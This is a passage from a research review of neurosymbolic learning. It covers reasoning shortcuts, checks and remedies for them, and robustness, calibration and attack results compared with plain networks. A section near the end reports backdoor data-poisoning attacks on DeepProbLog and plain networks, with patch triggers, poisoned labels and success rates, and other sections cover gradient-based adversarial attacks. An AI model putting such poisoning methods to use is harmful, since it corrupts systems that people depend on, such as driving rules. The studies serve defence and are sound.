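The bound correctly indicates that more informative rules reduce the risk, but it is loose. In digit addition, if a network gives its preferred pair a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other 99 pairs, η is 9,801 and the bound is about 12.4. Guessing at random among the 100 pairs has a symbol loss of only 4.6. Yang and colleagues' other restriction is pre-training that keeps the probability of every wrong symbol below a small limit. This can make γ small, but it assumes much of what label supervision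 was supposed to achieve. Extra training examples reduce only the part of the risk that comes from a limited sample.

### Checking the rules before training

He and Li's condition depends on the rules and the training examples, so someone can check it before training the network. A plain network has no written rules, so this check can't be applied to it. In April 2026, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino worked out how difficult the check is in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*.

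Their introductory example has images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two constraints. The readings for the images of 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the readings for the images of 1 and 2. If each image has to get a different digit, eight mappings satisfy the constraints:

| Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Image of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
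| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the constraint that the image of 1 is a 1 forces the image of 2 to be a 2. If each image must have a different digit, only the images of 0 and 3 can still be swapped, which leaves 2 mappings. If different images may share a digit, the constraint reduces 16 mappings to 4, because the image of 0 can take any of the four digits. Takemura and colleagues write in their introduction that it reduces 8 mappings to 4, which takes the 8 from the one-to-one case and the 4 from the other. The appendix of the longer version works through the one-to-one case and gets 2. In both cases, the remaining mappings disagree on two of the four digits, so He and Li's bound on the symbol error is one half.

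The relevant count depends on the training method. Takemura and colleagues develop their theory for one-to-one mappings because, they argue, a classifier should use each symbol exactly once. But label supervision alone doesn't enforce this, and the network that classifies pedestrians as red lights violates it. One of their benchmark tasks uses the digits 0 to 4 with the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Only the correct one-to-one mapping fits these sums. Without the one-to-one requirement, a network can also fit them by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

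If two symbols can be swapped without breaking the rules, there is a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues show that a shortcut can also exist when every such swap breaks a rule, so testing only swaps can miss it. For example, suppose three images should read 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each reading to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two symbols breaks a rule, but shifting all three gives 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1, both of which satisfy every rule.

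Deciding whether the rules fix the symbols is coNP-complete in general. A single alternative mapping proves that they don't, and it can be checked quickly. But when there is no alternative, no short proof of that is known to exist in every case. Takemura and colleagues prove coNP-completeness by translating logical formulas into constraints on symbols, so that each alternative mapping corresponds to one way of making the formula true. Showing that there are no alternatives then means showing that nothing makes the formula true. The same translation shows that counting the alternatives is #P-complete, the same class of difficulty as exact inference.

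These are worst-case results, and the check was fast on eight benchmark tasks. A general-purpose solver took about half a second or less for each, although it stopped after finding 10,000 mappings:

| Task | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (digits 0 to 4) | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (visual patterns) | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
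| CLE4EVR (visual scenes) | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

For the visual and driving tasks, Takemura and colleagues used two to eight made-up examples in place of the full datasets. More examples can only eliminate mappings, so a real training set may leave far fewer shortcuts than the table shows. But it can't eliminate all of them if the rules treat two symbols alike, as the simple driving rule does with pedestrians and red lights.

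### What shortcuts leave intact

Marconato and colleagues conclude that shortcuts don't make these systems unusable. A shortcut by definition gives accurate answers, and the symbolic layer keeps those answers consistent with the rules whatever the symbols stand for. An application that needs only accurate and valid answers is therefore unaffected. A certificate that small changes to an image can't alter a digit sum also still holds, because it covers only the sum.

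This reply is fair if the system's rules and the kind of data it sees stay the same, but weaker if either changes. Accuracy on familiar combinations of symbols doesn't ensure accuracy on combinations missing from the training data, and the ambulance example shows that new rules can lead to errors. Training the faulty network further can also cause problems. If the new task requires stopping at stop signs, the network may learn to report those as red lights too.

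The explanations become less accurate even though the rules stay the same. When the faulty network stops for a pedestrian, the program's explanation is that there was a red light, which would mislead an investigator about what the network had recognized.

Whether verification catches this fault depends on how the engineer states the property. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the ambulance never drives on while there is a pedestrian on the road, and states this using the symbol "pedestrian". The faulty network never outputs that symbol, so the property holds for every image and the proof succeeds, even though the ambulance still drives at the person. The verifier is working correctly, and a more precise one would return the same result.

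The fifth claim is therefore false in general. It holds if the rules, the training data and the network's design together leave only one possible mapping. Standard digit addition is such a case, which helps explain why Manhaeve and colleagues could reuse their digit network for two-digit numbers. That success is weak evidence for the claim in tasks whose rules treat several symbols alike. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how often shortcuts occur in real applications, though they cite many cases from standard benchmarks.

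Ordinary test scores don't show whether the symbols mean what their names say, because a network that learned the intended symbols can have the same accuracy as one that didn't. In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), all the methods trained without symbol labels reached similar accuracy on a driving task. Only a comparison with audited symbol labels showed that one method had learned slightly better symbols.

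## Detecting and correcting wrongly learned symbols

Developers can check for reasoning shortcuts in two ways. Before training, software can count how many ways of misreading the symbols would still give correct answers. After training, a person can label some symbols by hand and compare the labels with the network's output. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, which provides tools for both checks and a collection of tasks with known shortcuts.

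### Counting the alternatives before training

The counting tool in rsbench represents each mapping from true to predicted symbols as a grid of zeros and ones. It builds a logical formula whose solutions are the grids that give the right answer on every training example, then counts those solutions with a model counter. If the count is one, only the correct mapping fits the training examples.

Suppose the input is three handwritten bits and the answer is 1 only if all of them are 1. When the training data include all eight combinations, six mappings fit, because the network can output the bits in any order. If the answer is instead the exclusive-or of the bits, 24 mappings fit, because the network can also flip any two of them. With a single training example, 192 mappings fit for exclusive-or. For the first rule, 48 fit if the example's answer is 1 and 336 fit if it is 0, since seven of the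 eight combinations give 0.

The tool assumes that the network processes each object separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current model counters. Takemura and colleagues object that the tool also has to go through every combination of true symbols, about 387 million for one task with colored shapes. Their check uses a handful of examples instead. With either method, a high count of possible mappings is only a warning, because it doesn't show which one the network will learn.

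### Measuring the symbols after training

Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on answers alone, then compared its symbols with the true ones using the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the network finds most cases of a class and is usually right when it reports that class. They also measured collapse, the share of symbol values (or combinations of values) that the network never uses.

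| Task | F1 for answers | F1 for symbols | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Kand-Logic | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| SDD-OIA | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The task in MNIST-EvenOdd is to add two digits, which in training are either both even or both odd. The system added well while misreading nearly every digit, and it used only about four of the ten digits. The task in Kand-Logic is to decide whether images of colored shapes follow the same pattern, and in SDD-OIA it is to decide which actions are safe in computer-generated traffic scenes.

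For SDD-OIA, the researchers also changed the rules after training, as in the earlier ambulance example. DeepProbLog's F1 for actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62. A plain network, which has no written rules to update, fell from 0.93 to 0.47, but a plain network using features from a pretrained image model fell only from 0.90 to 0.81.

A network can have low collapse and still learn the wrong symbols. One that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 has no collapse. Catching this swap requires labels, but labeling one image of each digit would be enough. Road scenes need more labels because each image contains many symbols, and some are rare.

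A developer can also run a partial check without symbol labels by training several networks to answer perfectly and comparing the symbols they learn. If the networks disagree, the task has shortcuts, because without shortcuts all networks with perfect answers must agree on the symbols. Agreement is less conclusive, as Marconato and colleagues note, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

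### Adding rules and tasks

Writing a better rule can remove a shortcut. For the network that confuses pedestrians with red lights, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the constraint that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. The network would then break a rule whenever it mistook a pedestrian near a green light for a red light. It could still satisfy the rule by also failing to report the green light in those images. This remedy needs an expert but no symbol labels. It doesn't work for addition, where changing the rule would change the task.

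Another option is to train one network on several tasks that share symbols. In the previous section's example with only two training pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, there were 60 ways to read the four images. If the network must also predict whether the first digit in each pair is larger, 15 remain. If it must predict the product instead, 4 remain, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. All three tasks together leave only the correct reading, which Marconato and colleagues mistakenly say of the sum and product alone. Someone has to supply the answers for each task but does not have to label the digits.

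Takemura and colleagues automate the search for extra constraints. Their greedy repair algorithm finds a shortcut, picks a symbol that the shortcut gets wrong, and adds a constraint that requires that symbol to have its intended value, such as "the image of 1 is a 1". It repeats this until no shortcuts remain. Each constraint contains the same information as a symbol label.

The algorithm needed one or two constraints for each of four tasks involving digits. It needed 8 for a reduced version of the Kandinsky task and 21 for BDD-OIA, a driving task with real dashcam images. Those two tasks have 8 and 21 network outputs, so the algorithm fixed every output. On two other tasks, CLE4EVR and SDD-OIA, it failed even with 100 steps. Takemura and colleagues relate the SDD-OIA failure to the NP-hardness of finding the smallest repair. But the algorithm as they describe it never fixes the same output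 twice, so it should finish in at most 8 steps on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA. The failures more likely come from the implementation or from how the researchers encoded the tasks.

### Changing the training or the network

The most reliable remedy is to label symbols directly and add a loss for each labeled symbol the network gets wrong. In the worst case, the labels have to cover every combination of symbols, because a flexible network can fit the labeled combinations and misclassify the symbols in the rest.

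Reconstruction adds a second network that has to redraw the image from the symbols. This penalizes reading 2 and 4 as the same digit, because the shared symbol doesn't indicate which one to draw. It doesn't penalize the earlier shortcut that read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6, because each digit still gets a different symbol. Redrawing a road scene is much harder than redrawing a digit, and may require a person or another program to outline each object first.

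An entropy term rewards the network for using all the symbols about equally often across a batch of images. It takes little compute and discourages the network from collapsing onto a few symbols, but it does not ensure that the network gives each symbol the right meaning.

Processing each object separately stops the network from attributing one object's symbols to another, and in standard digit addition it removes every shortcut. It doesn't stop the network from confusing the color and shape of the same object. In road scenes, it requires a program that first finds the objects, and that program's mistakes become part of the training data.

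### A few labeled examples as prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, try to make better use of a small number of labels. Their network turns each image into a point in an abstract space. The prototype for a symbol is the average position of its labeled examples, and the network gives a new image a higher probability for symbols whose prototypes are closer. When the program's answer is wrong, training moves the image's point. This correction depends on the positions of the prototypes as well as on the rules, whereas in an ordinary network the correction for an unlabeled image depends only on the rules and the answer.

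They compared this with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The table gives digit F1 scores for DeepProbLog and for semantic loss, which uses the rules only to shape the training loss.

| Remedy | Digit labels used | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reconstruction | None | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | None | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Labels for two digits | Every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
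| Entropy and labels | Every 4 and 9 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| All three | Every 4 and 9 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Prototypes | One image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 |

None of the three older remedies worked alone for either system. For DeepProbLog, entropy combined with labels was enough, and reconstruction added almost nothing. Prototypes worked for both systems with ten labeled images.

On Kand-Logic, with nine labeled images, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's symbol F1 from 0.25 to 0.94. Most of this gain came from the labels themselves, since pretraining an ordinary network on the same images plus altered copies gave 0.91. On MNIST-EvenOdd, such pretraining gave only 0.55, so the prototypes mattered much more there. Prototypes also need labeled examples of nearly every symbol. The Kand-Logic score fell to 0.65 with one symbol unlabeled and to 0.42 with two.

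The results on real images were much weaker. For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labeled 126 frames with 21 symbols each. Symbol F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35. The network used more of its symbols but still got most of them wrong. In their theory, one example per symbol can replace labels for the whole dataset if images of the same symbol form a distinct cluster. This is plausible for digits but much less so for pedestrians and traffic lights on a busy street.

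The same experiments suggest that training on answers can undo what a network learned from labels. As the researchers added more unlabeled BDD-OIA frames, the symbols of an ordinary DeepProbLog network got worse, while the network with prototypes stayed stable.

### One network output per logical fact

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (July 2026) changes how the program connects to the network. It encodes the rules as a matrix with one row per rule and ties each network output to a single logical fact. An "and" of two facts with values 0.9 and 0.8 has the value 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If the two values add up to less than 1, the result is 0. Breaking a constraint activates a special fact that should always be false, which sends the error directly to the outputs involved.

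In one experiment, the training data had labels for every digit except 6. A rule stated that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. DeepProbLog mostly satisfied this rule by not calling the rotated images 9s, and never recognized a 6. The matrix method recognized 92.3% of the 6s. When 9 was the missing digit instead, it recognized 65.6% of the 9s. One-to-one grounding can't fully explain the difference, because NeurASP, which also has it, recognized none of the missing digits. DeepStochLog, a grammar-based system without it, did better than the matrix method on both digits.

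The second experiment started from the four sums of MNIST-Half (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4) and added others that narrow down the possible readings. These are the percentages of digits that each system read correctly:

| Training sums | Matrix method | NeurASP | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 41.1 | 41.1 | 0.2 |
| Plus 0 + 2 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 0.2 |
| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 0.2 |
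| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 0.2 |
| Plus all three | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.2 |

Zeros and ones make up about 41% of these test digits, so the first row is what one would expect if the two better systems read those correctly and misread the rest. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct mapping, because it fixes the 2, which then fixes the 3 and the 4. The matrix method still needed all three extra sums to get close to 100%.

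DeepProbLog's 0.2% is hard to attribute to shortcuts, because none remain in the last row. A failure in training or set-up is more likely. The rules printed in the paper are also narrower than addition, because they allow a sum of 5 only if the network reads a 2 and then a 3. If the experiments used these rules, each sum effectively labeled both digits, and the results show little about learning from answers alone.

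### Why independent predictions hide the ambiguity

If a shortcut can't be removed, the system can at least report which symbols are in doubt. Most current systems can't do this well because they predict each symbol independently to make exact probabilities easier to compute. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, prove that such a model cannot represent uncertainty over certain combinations of symbols.

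When the task is to compute the exclusive-or of two handwritten bits, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right. If the images show 1 and 0, a model that reflected this ambiguity would give the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each.

Let p be the probability that the first image shows a 1, and q the probability that the second does. With independent predictions, the program calculates

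P(different) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

If p and q are both 0.5, the result is 0.5, because half of the probability goes to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The result reaches 1 only if the network is certain of (1, 0) or certain of (0, 1). Training therefore pushes the network to be certain of one reading, but the labels don't show which one is right.

Van Krieken and colleagues wrote their proof partly in response to Faronius and Dos Martires, who were skeptical about when the independence assumption limits these systems in practice. Marra and colleagues reply that independence is a modeling choice. DeepProbLog's basic random choices are independent, but its rules can make symbols depend on each other. For example, a programmer could let the network's prediction for the second bit depend on the first bit. The program could then assign a probability of 1 to the bits being different, while each bit still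 has a 0.5 probability of being 1.

This reply is right about what the language can express, but the proof still applies to the many systems that predict symbols independently. Modeling the dependence between symbols is also not enough. A model that is certain of the wrong reading fits the labels as well as one that splits its probability evenly between the readings, so training needs something more that favors the even split.

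### Ensembles and diffusion models

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train several networks in turn to detect symbols that may have been learned wrongly. Each network is trained to get the answers right while disagreeing with the earlier ones about the symbols. BEARS then averages their predictions. If one network mistakes pedestrians for red lights and another mistakes red lights for pedestrians, the average is uncertain about both symbols but confident about green lights, on which the networks agree. Five to ten networks were enough in the experiments, and training time grows in proportion to their number.

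On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) for digits from 0.69 to 0.37. For answers, the error fell from 0.92 to 0.39 on sums missing from the training data but rose from 0.02 to 0.09 on familiar sums. On BDD-OIA, the overall error for symbols fell from 0.84 to 0.58, which is still large.

BEARS gave uncertain predictions for every digit in MNIST-Half except 0. If the networks process each image separately, the training sums also determine what a 1 is, so the uncertainty about 1 was unnecessary.

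*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a single network. It starts with all symbols hidden and reveals them in steps, each of which can depend on the symbols already revealed. In the two-bit example, it could choose the first bit at random and then always choose the opposite for the second. Predictions within a step are still independent, so the method can reuse existing ways of computing probabilities. An entropy term encourages it to spread its predictions over different readings. According to Marconato and colleagues, it matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in symbol accuracy on unfamiliar data.

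Neither method needs symbol labels or determines which reading is correct, but their output can still prevent harm. If a person steps in front of the ambulance and the system gives equal probability to "pedestrian" and "red light", the emergency rule gives "go" a probability of 0.5 instead of 1. An operator who requires near certainty before driving on would keep the vehicle stopped.

### How much labeling remains

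Uncertainty estimates can also reduce the number of labels needed. On the Kandinsky task, Marconato and colleagues started with ten labeled red squares, then requested labels for the objects the system was most uncertain about. With BEARS, symbol accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. With DeepProbLog's own uncertainty estimates, it leveled off at around 75%, no better than with randomly chosen objects.

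In principle, very few labels can be enough. Takemura and colleagues prove that, for one-to-one mappings with k shortcuts and r possible symbols, identifying the right mapping takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels. One label for each disputed symbol is always enough. In their example with images of 0 to 3, labeling the 0 and the 1 is enough if the network treats all images of the same digit alike.

For digits and simple shapes, then, the remaining effort is small, but these symbols are also the easiest to label in full. Avoiding labels would save far more work on a task like BDD-OIA, whose 16,082 training images would need about 338,000 symbol labels. The prototype experiment used 2,646 labels, less than 1% of that number, and most symbols were still wrong. In Marconato and colleagues' overview, no remedy that researchers have tried on BDD-OIA, including direct labeling, prevented all shortcuts.

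Extra tasks, better rules and separate processing can make symbol labels unnecessary for training if only one mapping remains when the possible mappings are counted. The count applies only to networks that fit the training answers perfectly and read all images of a symbol the same way. Checking whether a particular network meets both conditions still takes some labeled symbols.

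## Measured accuracy, robustness and calibration against plain networks

A system can perform well even if nobody has checked its symbols. The sixth claim is that systems with a logic program are measurably more accurate and more robust to altered inputs than plain networks, and need less training data. Much of the early evidence comes from Li and colleagues' 2023 tests of Scallop on eight applications.

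### A maze game and family stories

Scallop reached a 99.4% success rate in the Pac-Man game, against 84.9% for a plain network trained on 1,000 times as many games. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their program contains the rules of the game, which the plain network had to learn from rewards. Their perception network also looks at one cell of the grid at a time, so it doesn't have to learn that the image is a grid. The result therefore shows how much training written rules can replace when somebody already knows the rules, but not that Scallop learns more from the same information.

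Li and colleagues' other large gain was on CLUTRR, a benchmark of short stories about families that tests whether a model can infer how two people are related when the story doesn't say so directly. In Scallop's version, a language model picks out the stated relations and an eight-line program combines them, for example by deriving that a father's mother is a grandmother. They report a 25% improvement over baselines that included GPT-3 fine-tuned on the task. They trained on stories that require combining two or three relations and tested on stories that require up to ten. Scallop's accuracy fell more slowly than the baselines' as the number of relations grew.

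The program can combine any number of relations, but the language model extracted only 84.69% of the relations correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all ten relations in the longest chains right about 19% of the time. Li and colleagues found that most of Scallop's errors came from the neural part.

Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-3. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) lists a CLUTRR score of 73.2% for GPT-5, asked directly. The older GPT-4o scored at most 61.9% without hand-written rules, and 67.7% when it only read the stories and a solver applied rules written by experts. In July 2026, Chen and Ma, in *Reason Popper-ly*, broke down the accuracy of GPT-5.4 by the number of relations in the chain:

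| Method | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89.2% | 78.1% | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4 extracts facts, rules combine them | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.8% | 69.5% |
| Rules correct GPT-5.4's reasoning steps | 92.6% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 75.1% |

On the longest chains, correcting the steps also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 56.9% to 71.4%. A learning program proposed the rules. Chen and Ma then checked them against the correct table of family relations and filled in the gaps. Correct rules therefore still helped strong language models that had not been trained through them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may need less help.

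Current models hardly need rules when a puzzle states every relation. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) gave four models 500 short family puzzles. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-Max solved 98.4% and Gemma 4 31B solved 98.2%. When Pashby replaced the ordinary words with invented ones defined in the prompt, such as "nuk" for "is a parent of", the scores fell to 93.0% and 86.2%. Gemma solved more than 99% of both versions when allowed to reason first. A Datalog program gives the same answers whatever its relations are called, which is a small advantage over a model that has to interpret the names.

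### The same network with and without a program

A fair comparison has to use the same perception network in both systems. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, did this in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. In the digit tasks, a convolutional network processes each image. The plain version passes the results to a small learned network that picks the answer, while the Scallop version passes them to a program instead.

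One task was to count how many of several digits were a 3 or a 4. Richards and colleagues attacked both versions by using gradients to find the most damaging changes to the pixels. They allowed each pixel to shift by up to 0.03, or about eight brightness levels in an ordinary image, and gave the attack 100 steps. Their attack success rate is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

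| Images | Plain network | Scallop, k = 3 | Scallop, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.4% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Three | 10.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Five | 31.4% | 9.0% | 7.1% |

With five images, the plain network was 97.5% accurate before the attack and Scallop was 98.1% (k = 3) or 98.5% (k = 5). Under attack, accuracy fell to about 67% for the plain network and about 90% for Scallop. Under ordinary corruption such as fog, blur and rotation, the plain network lost 27.8% of its accuracy and Scallop lost about 14%.

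The attack's success rate against Scallop grows with the number of images about as fast as one would expect if each image had an independent chance of being misread. A rate of 3.2% for two images is about 1.6% per image, which would give about 8% for five. The same calculation for the plain network gives 13%, less than half the actual 31.4%. This suggests that much of the plain network's extra weakness is in the learned part that combines the images. An attacker can exploit that part by slightly altering several images at once, whereas the program gives the right count unless the network misreads a digit.

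For sums of three digits, the versions were again almost equally accurate, and attacks removed 18.1% of the plain network's accuracy and less than 7% of Scallop's. For sums of five digits, the plain network reached only 28.3% accuracy, compared with more than 96% for Scallop. Some of these sums are very rare. If all digits are equally common, five digits add up to 22 in 6% of cases but to 0 in only one in 100,000. Attacks on the five-digit task removed 99.1% of the plain network's accuracy, but this is weak evidence about robustness because the network had never learned the task.

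### Photographs, leaves and spoken words

The advantage disappeared when the program no longer did arithmetic or counting. The ranges below cover the different values of k that Richards and colleagues tried:

| Task | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, Scallop | Attack success, plain | Attack success, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% |
| LEAF-ID (leaves) | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
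| Common Voice (spoken words) | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The Scallop version predicts eleven properties and uses them to look up the class in a table. An airplane, for example, has wheels and wings and is a form of transportation. A photograph may not show all of these properties, such as the wheels of an airplane in flight. A dog is an animal and a mammal with none of the other nine properties, so the table gives the network little guidance on how to recognize one.

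Scallop lost a slightly smaller share of its accuracy to image corruption than the plain network for most values of k, but it was less accurate both before and after corruption, ending at 55% to 58% compared with 62%. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) found a similar pattern with LINC, a different kind of system in which a language model translates a problem into logic and a theorem prover solves it. When the facts in the problems were changed, LINC's accuracy changed by less than 5 points, while that of the purely neural methods generally changed by more than 10. But the neural methods were generally more accurate on both versions of the problems, so ranking systems by stability alone can put the less accurate one first.

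For leaves, Scallop predicts shape, margin and texture, then derives the species from them. For speech, it predicts up to six phonemes, the sounds that make up a word. Both Scallop systems were easier to attack than the plain networks. Richards and colleagues trained the two speech systems with different losses, so the logic program may not account for the whole difference in that task.

On the speech task, the plain network's accuracy differed by 6.5 points between speakers from well-represented and underrepresented groups. Scallop with k = 20 reduced this gap to 2.6 points and was slightly more accurate than the plain network, but with k = 3 the gap was 11.2 points.

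In the digit tasks, the program combines several images, which the plain network has to learn to do. The other tasks have only one input, and the program gives the perception network more to predict: 11 properties instead of 10 classes of photograph, 15 leaf attributes instead of 11 species, and 144 phoneme outputs instead of 13 words. This would explain why a program helps in the digit tasks and not in the others, although six tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

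### The network that drew the same path every time

The sixth task was Pathfinder, in which a model must decide whether dashed lines connect two dots. Li and colleagues had reported in 2023 that Scallop was 4% more accurate on this task than the plain convolutional network it was built on.

In the version that Richards and colleagues tested, the perception network outputs 1,024 dot symbols, one for each pixel of a 32-by-32 image, and 1,984 symbols for links between neighboring pixels. The program answers "connected" if a chain of links joins two dots. On accuracy alone, Scallop did slightly better than the plain network, scoring 72.7% with k = 1 and 73.4% with k = 3, compared with 72.6%.

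Richards and colleagues then plotted the predicted dots and links on top of the images, and they didn't match. The network predicted much the same small circuit in the same place for every image, wherever the real dots and lines were, and encoded its answer by switching a single dot on or off. When the dot was on, the program found two connected dots and correctly derived "connected". The network was classifying the images internally, and the program, which was meant to trace paths, only converted the state of that dot into an answer.

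This is a reasoning shortcut, and it is strong evidence against assuming that training on answers grounds the symbols. It is also good evidence for readability, because the symbols had a definite place in the image and a person could see that they were wrong without labeling any of them. The plain network may have used an equally poor method, but it had no dots or links to plot. Richards and colleagues note that someone who looked only at accuracy might have chosen the faulty system.

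Scallop was also more vulnerable to attack when it used the shortcut. Attacks removed 97.1% of its accuracy with k = 1 and 99.0% with k = 3, compared with 71.3% for the plain network. Richards and colleagues link the vulnerability to the shortcut, which is plausible because an attacker only has to flip one dot. But they examined this link on only one task, and Scallop was also easier to attack on the leaf and speech tasks, where they report no such shortcut.

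### Were the attacks strong enough?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a system is robust, because a better method might succeed. This is a particular concern with Scallop because the attacks follow gradients back through the program, and top-k proofs give no gradient to symbols that appear only in dropped proofs. An attack could therefore miss a weakness that is still there.

For digits, this effect is probably small. The network's current digit readings normally belong to the best proof of its current answer, so the attacker can still see how to make those readings less likely. Richards and colleagues partly checked this by reducing k to 1 after training, which hides more proofs. On sums of three digits, attack success fell only from 6.6% to 6.2% for the system trained with k = 3, and from 6.7% to 6.5% for the one trained with k = 5.

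A more convincing test would bypass the program and attack the digit network directly. An attacker who knows the rule can do this, because changing the reading of one digit always changes the sum. Richards and colleagues don't report such an attack, or one that works without gradients, so the low rates for Scallop on digits are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve. Certified robustness would rule out stronger attacks, but the certified shares of digit sums given earlier were for pixel changes 30 times smaller.

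The high rates on leaves and speech are more reliable, because the attacker found changes that worked. The size of the difference on Pathfinder is less certain. Scallop was so slow to evaluate that Richards and colleagues limited the attack to 10 steps. Those steps defeated Scallop almost completely, but a longer attack might have done the same to the plain network.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter the training data doesn't need gradients from the program. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and changes their labels. The trained system behaves normally unless the trigger is present. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on DeepProbLog, which uses exact inference, and on plain networks with the same image encoder. They poisoned 10% of the training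 examples and repeated each experiment five times. On clean images, the two kinds of system were about equally accurate.

In one task, the system reads a single digit and multiplies it by a known number that the attacker can't change. These are the success rates for three of the attacks that used a patch as the trigger, including two on computer-generated traffic scenes:

| Attacker's target | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
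|---|---|---|
| Product is 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Drive forward | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Drive forward and stop at once | 99.7% | 0% |

The rules forbid driving forward and stopping at the same time, so DeepProbLog never produced that output. For the other two targets, the program offered essentially no protection. If a network learns to classify the trigger as 0, every product becomes 0, whatever the known number is.

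Corallo and colleagues use this reasoning to predict an attack's success before training. For each target, they find the symbol that produces it for the largest share of the known numbers. A digit gives a product of 24 with at most one of the ten possible numbers, so a trigger that always makes the network read the same digit can succeed in only about 10% of cases. The measured rates were at or below that level. No two digits multiply to 13, so attacks with that target always failed.

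This protection comes from the rules, which prevented the learned trigger from producing certain answers, not from a better perception network. DeepProbLog's encoder still formed a separate cluster for images with the trigger, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

An attacker who wants any wrong answer, rather than a particular one, can usually avoid this obstacle. In one experiment, the poisoned labels were one higher than the true sums. The network could fit these labels by classifying each digit as the next one up, and the patch attack succeeded 92.6% of the time on DeepProbLog, compared with 98.4% on the plain network. For products, classifying a digit as one higher raises the answer by one only if the known number is 1. In that task, image warping and added reflections succeeded as triggers against DeepProbLog in only 0.6% and 12.7% of cases, although the patch still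 succeeded in about half. On the traffic scenes, DeepProbLog was no safer than the plain network. Its rules blocked contradictory actions but allowed driving forward at the wrong moment, which is much more dangerous.

### Confidence in the answers

Richards and colleagues measured calibration by the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and by the largest gap in any group of predictions with similar confidence.

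The average gaps were nearly identical for sums of two or three digits, at about 0.01 and 0.02. On CIFAR-10, Scallop's average gaps were larger, at 0.16 to 0.18 compared with 0.13 for the plain network. On speech, its average gap was 0.084 with k = 3 but 0.053 with k = 20, close to the plain network's 0.047. Scallop's largest gap was usually wider than the plain network's, even where its average gap was as small or smaller. When counting 3s and 4s in five images, its largest gap was at least 0.65, compared with 0.32 for the plain network.

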